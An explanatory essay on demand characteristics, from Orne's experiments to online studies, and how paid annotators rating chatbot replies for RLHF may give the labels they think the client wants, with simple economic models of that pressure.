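# Demand characteristics and requester-pleasing among paid annotators

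## Paid annotation and the idea of demand characteristics

Demand characteristics are cues in a study or task that participants use to infer what the person running it expects or wants. The psychiatrist Martin Orne developed the idea in 1959 for laboratory experiments, where participants sometimes behave as they think the researcher hopes they will. People paid to label data or rate chatbot replies also have good reason to wonder what the requester wants, because the requester writes their instructions, checks their answers and decides whether they get more work.

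Suppose a contract rater is comparing two chatbot replies to a man who has shared a short story and asked if it is any good. The first reply coolly lists the story's faults. The second praises the ending, which deserves it, and then names the most serious fault. The rater thinks the second reply is better because it is fairer to the story and more useful to its author. But the guidelines contain long warnings against flattery and no rule about praise that a user has earned. The rater infers from their general tone that the client would prefer the cooler reply, and so picks the first. The client receives the label "first reply better" and no record that the rater thought otherwise.

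Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. One instruction guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor has to work out how much warmth is appropriate, and will probably suspect that the client already has a view.

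### From instructions to payment

The requester is the person or organisation that commissions and pays for labels, also called the client when a firm does the work. The annotator, or rater, may be a crowdworker who picks up small tasks on an open platform or a contract rater who works through a firm. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the workforce behind current chatbots includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

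Academic researchers made heavy use of Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). A requester wrote instructions, set a reward and posted the task. A worker accepted it and submitted an answer, which the requester then approved or rejected. Approval released the money. The platform told workers that requesters alone decided whether to approve and pay for work, but if a requester did nothing, it approved the work automatically after a set time.

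According to CloudResearch's *rejecting workers*, a help page for requesters, a worker whose submission is rejected loses the pay for that task and also drops in approval rate, the share of past submissions that requesters have accepted. A low rate can keep a worker out of later studies.

Few requesters can reread every answer, so many automate the check. In one example from Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases*, a worker screens 20 photos for inappropriate content. The requester has already decided the answers for 5 of them, and uses the worker's answers only if at least 4 of those 5 match. Annotators call such items gold questions. Another Amazon Mechanical Turk example checks for agreement between workers. Two workers categorize a product, and if they disagree, the system brings in a third. Both checks make sense when an item has a right answer. When the answer is a matter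 of taste or degree, though, a worker who expects a gold question has a reason to guess what the requester would say, and a worker facing an agreement check has a reason to guess what other workers would say.

Comparing chatbot replies is often a matter of taste or degree. A preference label is a record that a rater judged one AI response better than another, or gave a response a score. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which predicts the response that raters would favour. In the usual version the reward model assigns each response a number, r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

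1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot toward responses with high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Raters' random errors mostly add noise to the scores. But if a few hundred raters read the same guidelines and draw the same conclusion about what the client likes, the reward model will fit that conclusion just as it would fit a real preference.

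### Orne's experiments

*The Person Behind the Look*, a book chapter on the motives of research participants, describes an experiment in which Orne invented a symptom of hypnosis. He wanted to know how much of a hypnotised person's behaviour came from the trance and how much from ideas about how hypnotised people behave. Students in two sections of a psychology course watched a demonstration of hypnosis. In one section, the hypnotised volunteers showed "catalepsy of the dominant hand", a rigidity of the hand they wrote with, and the class heard that this was a standard reaction. The other section saw the same demonstration without the symptom. An experimenter then hypnotised nine volunteers from each section without knowing which demonstration they had seen. Five of the nine from the first section showed the invented symptom, and none from the second did. Three people in the second group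 went rigid in both hands, which Orne thought the experimenters had suggested to them by repeatedly testing for catalepsy.

Orne (1962) gave the best-known statement of the idea in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defining demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory itself and the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought participants act on such guesses because they want to be a "good subject" whose session helps the study succeed.

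His evidence for that motive is rather loose. When told to do five push-ups, acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Orne also tried to find a task so pointless that participants would refuse it. He gave them some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them he would be back eventually. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they still went on for hours. Orne called this work "highly informal", with three or four people in a group. It also demonstrates obedience to instructions, which is different from adjusting one's answers to suit a hypothesis.

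Orne and Karl Scheibe ran a better-controlled experiment. Researchers at the time were reporting that people deprived of sights and sounds showed mental disturbances, and Orne suspected that the release forms and the panic button were causing some of these disturbances. He put participants in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button. The other group, of 10 people, had no button and knew that they were controls. Of 14 measures of disturbance, 13 differed in the direction Orne had predicted. Only 6 of these passed a lenient 10% significance test, but the combined result was strong (one-tailed p = .001). The room and the hours were the same for everyone, so the difference had to come from how people understood the situation.

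Orne (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later distinguished the experiment the investigator intends from the one the subject perceives. Similarly, in annotation, the rater may be doing a slightly different task from the one the client intends.

Two of Orne's other observations make demand effects harder to study than this suggests. A demand effect is the change in answers that comes from acting on the cues. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, insist on separating cues from effects, since a person can notice a cue and ignore it. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest" and push their answers the other way. If that is right, an experiment that announces its hypothesis could miss the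 most effective kind of cue.

Orne also believed that much of the response was unconscious. Corneille and Lush go further, arguing that cues can change what people experience as well as what they report. They cite a 1966 study in which participants had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It never did, yet about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted some. After months of warnings about flattery, a rater might similarly come to find warm replies cloying. The rater's label would then be an honest opinion, so asking whether it was sincere would not reveal the change.

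### What participants want

Other psychologists agreed that participants interpret the situation but disagreed about how they respond. By the 1970s, psychologists had settled on a few roles. Orne's good subject cooperates. The negativistic subject works out the hypothesis and tries to undermine it. Flay (1972), in *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments*, recounts how students at one large university, resentful of compulsory participation, described "beating the researcher" in ways the researcher never found out. The apprehensive subject worries about how the experimenter will judge them as a person. The faithful subject follows the instructions and sets aside any suspicions.

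Some direct evidence supports the cooperative role. In Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008), a confederate told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before they began, and they tended to confirm it, though this depended on their attitude to the experiment and the experimenter. Corneille and Lush add that none of them admitted afterwards to having known it.

Studies that set the motives against each other have produced less agreement. Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose designed a study in which going along with the hypothesis would make participants look bad, and found that participants chose to look good. John Adair and B. S. Schachter modified the study and got the opposite result. A third team then found, again, that participants chose to look good. *The Person Behind the Look* concludes only that several motives operate at once. Christensen's *Positive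 Self-Presentation* is more critical, arguing that none of the four roles had conclusive support and that a general wish to present oneself well would explain the findings more simply.

I would treat the roles as names for motives that one person can have in the same afternoon.

The roles make more sense as motives than as types of people, and one person can have several of them in the same afternoon. They also need adjusting for paid work. Flay notes that even among volunteers for a sensory deprivation experiment, 50% said they had come out of curiosity, 21% for the money and only 7% to help science. A contract rater is mostly there for the money. The client whom the rater might like to help also grades the work, directly or through a firm, so helpfulness and worry about the grade will usually favour the same answer. Sigall's experiment could separate these two motives, but an ordinary annotation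 job seldom does.

### Telling requester-pleasing from its neighbours

Requester-pleasing means giving the answer a rater thinks the requester wants when the rater's own judgment differs. Several other habits produce similar-looking labels even though the rater either hasn't guessed what the requester wants or already agrees with that guess.

Satisficing is giving an answer that is just good enough, to save effort. A rater who skims the two replies about the short story and picks the longer one is satisficing. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that contractors lost their jobs reviewing ChatGPT prompts because they had used AI tools, and they were probably satisficing too. Unlike a rater who overrides their own judgment to please the client, a satisficer has often formed no judgment. More time and care should improve a satisficer's labels,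 but a rater who wants to please the client may only find more hints by studying the guidelines more closely. The two behaviors can overlap, since going with the client's apparent taste is sometimes the quickest way to settle a hard comparison.

Raters may give answers that make them look good, a tendency psychologists call social desirability. A rater who privately finds a crude joke harmless might mark it offensive to avoid seeming like someone who laughs at such things, even if the client has no opinion about jokes. Thomas, Hall and colleagues (1979), in *Evaluation Apprehension, Social Desirability, and the Interpretation of Test Correlations*, linked this tendency to the fear of being judged. They gave students a questionnaire about anxiety and had half of them write their names on it. The named students reported fewer symptoms, averaging 13.6 against 17.2 for the anonymous ones, although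 with 58 people in the analysis the difference fell short of the usual 5% significance level. The groups differed only in whether they were asked for a name, so concern for their own image is a likelier explanation than a guess about the hypothesis.

Requester-pleasing is hardest to distinguish from following an instruction that fixes the standard. If the guidelines require raters to mark every reply that gives a drug dose as unsafe, a rater may think a reply about aspirin is harmless and still mark it unsafe. The label differs from the rater's opinion, but the rater is applying the client's definition of "unsafe" for this job, not guessing what the client wants. Most guidelines mix rules of that kind with phrases like "appropriately warm", which settle some cases and leave others open. The rater with the short story followed an instruction by watching for flattery, but went beyond it by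 marking down praise that the story had earned.

Laboratory research offers a starting point for estimating how often paid raters act on what they guess a requester wants, and how much that changes their labels. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues about the hypothesis, and found an average shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation toward it (g = 0.21). That is small, but the effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a large shift toward the hypothesis or a moderate one away from it. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. In *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) found only seven eligible studies, one of them an experiment, and suggested that researchers stop using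 the term "demand characteristics" without qualification.

Raters who answer according to what they think the client wants are not always making an error. A psychologist almost never wants participants to play along with the hypothesis, but a client may want raters to apply the client's taste. In the opening case, the label is wrong if the client wanted to know which reply the rater found better, but right if the client wanted its own preference for cool replies applied and the rater guessed that preference correctly. People disagree about whether a preference label should record the rater's preference or the client's.

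## A model of when a rater answers to the requester's wish

A client's wish changes a label only if the rater notices a cue and forms a belief from it about what the client wants, is motivated to act on that belief, and is able to change the answer. *Research Artifacts and the Social Psychology of Psychological Experiments* describes this as a chain of likelihoods, from receptivity to motivation to capability. Suppose 60% of raters pick up a hint in the guidelines, half of those want to follow it, and 90% of those who want to follow it can. Then 27% of all raters follow the hint (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). If any of the three figures is zero, no raters follow it.

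A rater's belief about what the requester wants can change without the rater's answer changing. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some online participants that the researchers expected people to give away more of a dollar than they normally would. Later, 57% of these participants named large gifts as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those who had been told nothing. The first group gave 35 cents and the second gave 32, a difference that chance could easily explain.

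Capability rarely limits raters, since they can choose the other reply with one click. It can matter at the ends of a scale, because a rater who already thinks a reply deserves full marks cannot raise the score to please the requester.

### Wrong guesses and changed minds

Corneille and Lush divide participants into those who guess the hypothesis correctly, those who guess wrongly and those who have no guess, though they doubt that many people truly have no guess. Participants then either comply with the hypothesis they believe is being tested or react against it. Someone who guesses wrongly can therefore work against the real hypothesis while trying to help, or support it while trying to undermine it.

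The same thing could happen with the short story and its two replies. One rater remembers the warnings about flattery and picks the cool reply, while another remembers the phrase "appropriately warm" and picks the kinder one. Both are trying to please the client, who may attribute their disagreement to taste.

Corneille and Lush largely set payment aside as a motive. They argue that people who expect money for a study will usually do a decent job, but that this has nothing to do with the hypothesis. That is reasonable when everyone who finishes gets paid, but it fits annotation less well, because a client who dislikes an answer may refuse to pay for it.

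Their framework also covers how participants produce the expected answer. Some fake it, reporting something they do not feel. Others deliberately imagine the expected experience until they have it, much as people at a horror film feel fear while knowing that the monster is an actor. A less familiar possibility is what Corneille and Lush call phenomenological control, in which participants unknowingly generate the experience to meet an expectation, and it feels involuntary.

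Corneille and Lush's main example is the rubber hand illusion. A participant looks at a fake hand while their own lies out of sight, and an experimenter strokes both with brushes in sync. Many participants report feeling the touch on the rubber hand, or feeling that the hand is theirs. Psychologists usually explain this by how the brain combines sight and touch. But people who only hear the procedure described expect much the same pattern of results, including the difference between strokes that are in sync and strokes that aren't. People who respond strongly to imaginative suggestion, such as being told that an arm is paralysed, also tend to report a stronger illusion. Corneille and Lush think it implausible that so many participants are lying. Researchers still dispute whether suggestion explains all of the illusion or only part of it.

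Only the faker is engaged in requester-pleasing, since the other two believe the answers they give. A rater who fakes a taste for cool replies can stop as soon as the client stops checking, but one who has acquired the taste will probably keep it for some time.

A preference that someone acquires for a job may be sincere and still not apply outside it. Corneille and Lush imagine participants who come to like a brand of toilet paper after seeing it paired with puppies, because they think the study requires them to like it. Pedestrians who see the same pairing on a billboard may not consider it their job to like the brand. Likewise, a rater might sincerely prefer replies with a cool tone at work but be put off by them at home.

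Corneille and Lush offer this framework as a way of organising knowledge, and researchers have not tested most of its combinations. The framework also provides no way to calculate how far an answer will move. Economists have a simple model for calculating this.

### A weight on pleasing the experimenter

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, assume that a participant picks the action with the highest total value, and that pleasing the experimenter is part of that value. With x for the action and s for the experimenter's wish, the participant maximises

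U(x) = v(x) + φ · x · E[s].

The action x might be an amount of money, an amount of effort or a rating. The payoff v(x) covers everything the participant would care about if there were nobody to please, including money, effort and personal taste. The experimenter wants to measure the "natural" action, which is the one that maximises v alone. The wish s is +1 if the experimenter benefits from high actions and −1 if she benefits from low ones. The participant does not know s, so they act on its expected value, E[s], given the instructions and the rest of the setting. The weight the participant puts on pleasing the experimenter is φ.

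An earlier version of the paper, by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), gives the expected value, E[s], as twice the probability that the experimenter wants a high action, minus one. E[s] is 1 for a participant who is certain that the experimenter wants a high action, 0.4 for one who thinks it 70% likely, and 0 for one who thinks it 50% likely.

The rater's best action x satisfies v′(x) + φE[s] = 0, where pleasing the client a little more would lose as much as it gains. If a rater thinks a reply deserves 6 out of 10, and feels discomfort of (c/2)(x − 6)² at giving a score of x, the best score is 6 + φE[s]/c. With φ = 5, c = 1 and a 70% suspicion that the client wants low scores, the rater gives a 4. A rater who is more bothered by misreporting, with c = 4, gives a 5.5. The rater gives the natural score of 6 if φ is zero or if the client seems equally likely to want high and low scores.

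De Quidt and colleagues take no position on why φ might be above zero. They mention altruism, a wish to conform and the hope of a reward as possible reasons, and they expect φ to depend on who runs the experiment, for instance a researcher or a firm. φ can also be negative, meaning that the participant does the opposite of what the experimenter seems to want, as about 5% of participants did in one of their experiments.

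Beliefs come from signals. Suppose a signal is correct with probability p and is otherwise a coin toss. Starting from no opinion, a participant who sees it ends up with an E[s] of p in the direction of the signal. Two independent signals that agree, with strengths p₁ and p₂, combine to give

(p₁ + p₂) / (1 + p₁p₂).

If the tone of some guidelines has a strength of 0.4, it leaves a rater 70% sure of what the client likes. A reviewer's comment of the same strength raises that to about 84% if it points the same way, or brings it back to 50% if it points the other way.

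A client might try to cancel the signals by writing "there are no right or wrong answers". The 2017 version allows for this by letting s also take the value zero, meaning that the experimenter wants the natural action. Participants who do not completely believe the statement weigh it against the other cues, so their answers move toward the natural action without reaching it. The statement works fully if participants treat it as a clearer version of the information in the other cues, but that is hard to achieve with one sentence in a long set of guidelines.

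Randomly assigning people to conditions does not solve the problem either. De Quidt and colleagues imagine someone who would naturally give $4 out of $10, whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. In the condition where the recipient knows, this person infers that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. In the other condition, the person infers that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment shows a $5 effect when the true effect is zero. A client who tests two sets of guidelines on two random groups of raters could likewise conclude that one set had made raters more perceptive when it had only made the client's taste easier to guess.

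They add that perceived demand is sometimes part of what a researcher wants to measure. People in ordinary jobs respond to what they think the employer wants, so a study of how pay affects work might properly include that response. A client who wants raters to apply the client's taste could likewise argue that this response belongs in the labels.

### A rater who expects review

De Quidt and colleagues did not write about data labelling. What follows is an illustration that adapts their model to it, with invented numbers. A rater has to choose between two replies and has a view about which is better. The terms are:

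- w, the pay for the item;
- L, the value of the future work the rater would lose because of a rejection;
- q, the chance, as the rater sees it, that the reviewer favours the other answer;
- a, the chance that the client reviews the item;
- h, the value the rater puts on reporting their own view, in money.

The client pays for all unreviewed work. If the client reviews the item, we assume the reviewer rejects whichever answer they do not favour. The rater loses w + L when an answer is rejected.

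If the rater reports their own view, the chance of rejection is aq, so the expected value is

w − aq(w + L) + h.

If the rater gives the other answer, the chance of rejection is a(1 − q), and the expected value is

w − a(1 − q)(w + L).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the rater reports their own view only if

h > a(2q − 1)(w + L).

This is the model of de Quidt and colleagues with only two possible actions. The term 2q − 1 is the expected wish, and a(w + L) replaces φ, so the rater follows that wish out of fear of losing money rather than a desire to please.

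Suppose w is $0.10, L is $0.90 and q is 0.7. If the client reviews every item, the threshold is 1 × 0.4 × $1.00, or $0.40. A rater who would give up $0.50 to report an honest view does so, but one who would give up only $0.30 gives the other answer. If the client reviews one item in ten, the threshold falls to $0.04 and both raters answer honestly. If raters' values of h were spread evenly between $0 and $1, 40% would give the other answer under full review and 4% under one-in-ten review.

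When every item is reviewed, even the safer answer has a 30% chance of rejection, so its expected value is $0.10 − $0.30, a loss of 20 cents. A rater who could skip the item without penalty would do so unless reporting their own view was worth more than 60 cents to them. When one item in ten is reviewed, the safer answer earns an expected 7 cents and the rater's own view earns 3 cents plus h.

### What moves the threshold

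The threshold rises in direct proportion to the amount of review and to the cost of a rejection. In the example, nine tenths of the pressure comes from L. Raising the pay does not reduce this pressure. At 20 cents an item, the threshold under full review is $0.44, because the rater has more to lose.

L will vary a great deal between workers. Woodley and colleagues, who note that online participants may fear losing money and reputation if their work is rejected, admitted only people with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%. A worker with 5 rejections in 550 submissions qualifies with a rate of 99.1%, but one more rejection would lower it to 98.9% and exclude the worker from any study with that rule. A worker with no rejections in 550 submissions would still have a rate of 99.8% after one rejection. If the inequality is roughly right, workers just above a cutoff should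 give requesters the answers they want more often than workers with clean records.

Ambiguous items should lead raters to please the requester more often. When one reply is plainly better, the rater expects the reviewer to see that too, so q is close to zero, the threshold is negative and the honest answer is also the safest. When the replies are close in quality, q can rise above one half. The rater also has a weaker opinion, so h is probably smaller.

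But a rater has reason to misreport only if the item is ambiguous and the client's preference is clear. At q = 0.5 the threshold is zero, however harsh the review, because neither answer is safer than the other. Even a very anxious rater then has no reason to misreport. Vague guidelines therefore cause pleasing only when raters can infer from them which answer the client prefers. The same inequality applies to agreement-based pay, with q as the chance that other raters favour the other answer.

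The effect of pressure also depends on the form of the question. On a ten-point scale, even a faint suspicion about what the client wants shifts the score slightly. When choosing between two replies, a rater gives the honest answer until the pressure passes the threshold h, then switches to the one the client wants. A client who compares one rater's choices under light and moderate review might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that review is harmless.

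### What the inequality leaves out

Few raters will do this arithmetic, and most reviewers are less strict than the one in the example. On a matter of taste, many would accept either reply. If reviewers rejected only one in five of the answers they disagreed with, the threshold under full review would drop from 40 cents to 8. A rater's choice depends on how strict they think reviewers are, and a rater who has never had a rejection explained may well overestimate that strictness.

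The inequality also omits the rater's feelings about the client. Adding gratitude as an amount g makes the pressure (2q − 1)(a(w + L) + g). If g is 5 cents and q is 0.7, the rater's threshold is 2 cents even when the client reviews nothing. Resentment makes g negative. Under one-in-ten review, a g of −10 cents would cancel the fear of rejection, and stronger resentment could lead the rater to pick the answer the client seems to dislike.

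Deference to the client's expertise is harder to add because the inequality treats the rater's view as fixed. Suppose a client's guidelines, written by pharmacists, treat a certain warning about aspirin as essential. A rater who had thought the warning fussy may conclude that the pharmacists know better. The rater's label and view then both change, so there is no longer a gap between them for h to apply to. For the same reason, the inequality cannot describe the people in Corneille and Lush's framework who come to experience what they think they should.

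Habit would make the predictions about review less accurate. After three months of having every item reviewed, a rater may have stopped asking which reply they prefer, and may keep choosing the cool one after the client cuts review to one item in ten. The threshold falls to 4 cents that day, but the rater's labels could take weeks to change.

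## Experiments that tell online participants what the researcher expects

Researchers can test whether people act on a researcher's wishes by telling them what those wishes are. De Quidt and colleagues did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. Around 16,000 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval rates above 95%. The rest came from a market research panel that resembled the US population in age, income, region and gender. Each person did one of 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics. In the dictator game, for example, they decided how much of a dollar to give to another participant. In the effort task, they pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, some for a bonus and some for no extra money.

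The researchers added one sentence to the instructions. The weak version began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and said they would give more, or work harder, than they normally would. Another group read the same sentence with "less". Both sentences were honest, because the researchers did expect each group to change its behavior in the direction stated. The strong version began "You will do us a favor if you" and asked one group for more and another for less.

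With the weak cues, the "more" and "less" groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks chance could explain the difference. (A standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person.) With the strong cues, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations. In the dictator game, the average gift was 38 cents in the "more" group and 32 cents in the "less" group with weak cues, and 43 and 25 cents with strong cues. These differences are between groups pushed in opposite directions, so a single cue will usually move people by less.

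In de Quidt and colleagues' unpaid effort task, the weak cues changed what participants thought the researchers wanted but had no detectable effect on how hard they worked. When asked afterwards, 79% of people who had read the weak "harder" cue thought the researchers wanted high effort, compared with 28% of those who had read the weak "less hard" cue. The strong cues gave almost the same split, 78% to 30%, but effort also differed by 0.78 standard deviations between the two groups.

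Under De Quidt and colleagues' model, this would be because the strong cue left people surer of what the researchers wanted, which a question with two possible answers cannot measure. Alternatively, people may care more about what researchers want when asked for a favour. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, 999 participants made the same kind of decision twice, the second time with a strong cue. About 65% changed their decisions in the requested direction, and about 30% did not change them. De Quidt and colleagues also estimated the monetary value of the wish to please. In the effort task, being certain that the researchers wanted hard work raised effort about as much as an extra 0.2 cents per 100 points, when the standard bonus was one cent.

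### How opposite cues bound an answer

Nobody can observe the natural answer directly, because even ordinary instructions contain hints about what the researcher wants. De Quidt and colleagues' solution was to push people both ways and assume that the natural answer lies somewhere in between. If a⁻ is the average answer after a "less" cue, a⁺ the average after a "more" cue and a the natural average, then

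a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺.

By this reasoning, natural giving in the dictator game lies between 32 and 38 cents if the weak cues set the bounds, and between 25 and 43 cents if the strong cues do. The second range is more likely to contain the true amount, but it is less useful because it is wider.

The method works only if people, on average, go along with the cues instead of defying them, and if the explicit cue is at least as informative as the hints already in the task. Suppose raters would naturally give a reply 6 out of 10, but the tone of the guidelines has pulled them down to 4. Telling them that the client expects higher scores might bring them up to 5, and telling them that the client expects lower scores might take them down to 3.5. The resulting range, 3.5 to 5, would not include the natural score of 6.

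De Quidt and colleagues think that stating the hypothesis plainly influences participants more than the hints in a typical study do. They checked this against five earlier dictator games in which researchers had changed something that might create demand, such as whether the experimenter could link a gift to its giver. On average those changes cut giving by about 21%, close to the 17% difference between the two weak cues. But two of the five studies found reductions of 61% and 37%, compared with a 42% difference between the strong cues. The comparison is loose because anonymity may also change how generous people want to be, but it suggests that a setting can sometimes influence people more than a sentence announcing what the researcher expects. Months of guidelines and reviewers' comments could well influence annotators in this way.

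### When a shared bias cancels out

Most experimenters care less about the level of an answer than about the difference between two conditions. Call the demand effect d₁ in one condition and d₀ in the other. Then

observed difference = true difference + d₁ − d₀.

If people in both conditions give 5 cents extra to please the researcher, the average gift is 5 cents too high, but the difference between the conditions is still right. The extra 5 cents is therefore a problem for a researcher measuring how generous people are, but not for one testing whether anonymity makes them less generous.

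Opposite cues can bound a difference too. The smallest plausible difference comes from pairing a "less" cue in the first condition with a "more" cue in the second, and the largest from doing the reverse:

a⁻₁ − a⁺₀ ≤ true difference ≤ a⁺₁ − a⁻₀.

In the effort task, a bonus of one cent per 100 points raised the average score by 541 points. The estimated range for the true effect was 530 to 588 points with the weak cues and 177 to 949 with the strong cues. Pay therefore made people work harder even when the researchers asked paid participants to slack off and unpaid ones to try harder, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

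### Paying people to confirm the hypothesis

Political scientists have a similar worry about survey experiments, in which respondents read slightly different versions of a question. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. Respondents came from MTurk in the first three surveys and from the survey company Qualtrics in the other two.

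In one design, respondents said whether a white supremacist group should be allowed to hold a rally, some of them after reading an article stressing free speech. In another, they said whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not a democracy. Respondents in the third read about a welfare recipient described as unlucky or lazy, and those in the fourth saw a CV with a stereotypically white or African American name. In the fifth, respondents chose which of two news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC they would rather read.

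Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson gave some respondents a hint about its purpose or a full statement of the hypothesis. In one survey they gave different groups opposite predictions. For the news task, they told one group that people would prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and another that people would prefer more critical outlets because they like to think of themselves as open-minded. They measured how much this information changed the difference between experimental conditions and found no sign that it helped to confirm the hypothesis. In one version of the news task, respondents moved slightly away from the hypothesis, but this did not recur when the researchers repeated it.

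The researchers next told some participants the hypothesis and promised them a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported it. On MTurk, the effect of calling the country that was developing nuclear weapons a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. The effect of the welfare recipient's description grew by 5 points, which was borderline significant. Among Qualtrics respondents, the bonus had no detectable effect in any of the four designs tried. It also had no detectable effect on average across all the experiments that offered it.

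Many respondents may not have been reading. Without being told the hypothesis, about a third picked the right one from a list. Stating it in the first survey raised that share by only 14 percentage points for the rally experiment and 19 for the news experiment. The rises were smaller on Qualtrics than on MTurk, and Mummolo and Peterson suspect that the Qualtrics respondents were less attentive. If a statement reaches only 19 people in 100 and changes their answers by 20 percentage points, the average moves by less than 4 points, which a survey could easily miss.

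Inattention reduces demand effects in surveys, but it offers little protection in a labelling project, because clients want raters who read the instructions and they pay for checks to remove those who don't.

Mummolo and Peterson also looked for people who might have been trying to help the researcher all along. They compared how respondents who had guessed the purpose of one experiment and those who had not behaved in the next. Among people who had received no information in the first experiment, those who had guessed its purpose showed an effect about 6 percentage points larger than the others, although chance could explain the gap. Even if the whole gap came from a wish to help, it would have inflated the average result by only two or three points. They then subtracted three points from 40 effects that other researchers had found in survey experiments, and only two of those effects stopped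 being statistically significant.

### Trying to manufacture a finding

A small average shift might still reverse a conclusion. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imagined an "ill-intentioned" researcher who asks for higher answers in one condition and lower answers in the other. They used the strong wording, which told participants that they would do the researchers a favour by taking a higher or lower action than normal. In the laboratory version, participants saw the sentence in red and heard a recording of it.

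The study included 236 undergraduates from a university laboratory's pool, 756 people on MTurk and 732 on Prolific, another site where researchers recruit paid participants. Everyone took part online, but the undergraduates followed laboratory procedures and played for larger sums. The eight decisions included pricing lottery tickets, choosing between earlier and later payments, and sharing money with a food bank.

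Asking for the favour changed people's answers surprisingly little. Compared with giving no cue, asking for higher answers raised them by 0.10 standard deviations among the laboratory undergraduates, 0.15 on MTurk and 0.10 on Prolific. Asking for lower answers lowered them by 0.08 on MTurk and 0.10 on Prolific, and had no significant effect on the undergraduates. The online gap between participants asked for higher answers and those asked for lower ones was about 0.2, a third of what de Quidt and colleagues found with nearly the same wording.

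Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the worker pool may have changed, or that differences in design or quality control were responsible. The wording may also have mattered, because "Give more to the other participant" is easy to follow, while someone asked to take a "higher action" has to work out what that means for each decision.

None of the established findings disappeared or reversed. In the laboratory group, for example, the food bank received an average of $8.92 when nobody matched the donations and $17.54 when the researchers matched them dollar for dollar, a difference of $8.62. When the researchers asked people to give less if their gifts were matched and more if they weren't, the difference fell to $6.20, which was still far too large to be due to chance.

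It was easier to create an effect where none existed. Participants could move up to $9 from an earlier payment to one a week later and earn 20% interest. Earlier research suggested that they would move about the same amount whether the first payment was due today or tomorrow, and the undergraduates did. Opposite cues produced a significant difference in both online groups but not among the undergraduates.

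The online groups were a little more responsive, but they were also three times as large. Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but bias does not. In a simple comparison of two groups of 80 people, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations caused by bias is about 1.3 standard errors, which looks like chance. With 250 people in each group, it is about 2.2 standard errors and statistically significant by the usual test. With 50,000 labels, a far smaller bias could produce a significant result, and the client would have no way of telling it from a real preference.

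### The average and the spread

Woodley and colleagues came closest to a clear null result. They preregistered three experiments, including the giving experiment described earlier, and ran them on Prolific with 2,254 participants in total. In all three, participants' beliefs changed but their behaviour did not. In de Quidt and colleagues' similar dictator game, the weak "more" cue raised gifts by 7 cents, compared with 3 cents in Woodley and colleagues' experiment. Both effects are in the same direction, and they are so small that it is not surprising that only one team found a significant difference.

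*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* puts 252 such effects, from the 52 studies mentioned earlier, on one scale. The scale is g, the difference between the average answers of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with and without the cue, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a correction that slightly reduces the estimate when samples are small. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. A positive g here means the cue moved people toward the hypothesis.

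The average of 0.21 standard deviations has a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. If raters' scores for a reply have a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of that size is about 0.4 points and would move a typical rater from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

The confidence interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average, and it narrows as they add studies. Someone planning a new study, or a labelling job, has a different problem. They want to know what will happen in their own case, and the cases vary. True effects differed between studies with a standard deviation of 0.28, and between effects within the same study with a standard deviation of 0.18. Combining these gives

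√(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33.

The prediction interval runs from −0.46 to 0.89, and a new effect should fall within it about 95% of the time. The interval extends about two standard deviations either side of the average effect of 0.21, with a small allowance for uncertainty about that average.

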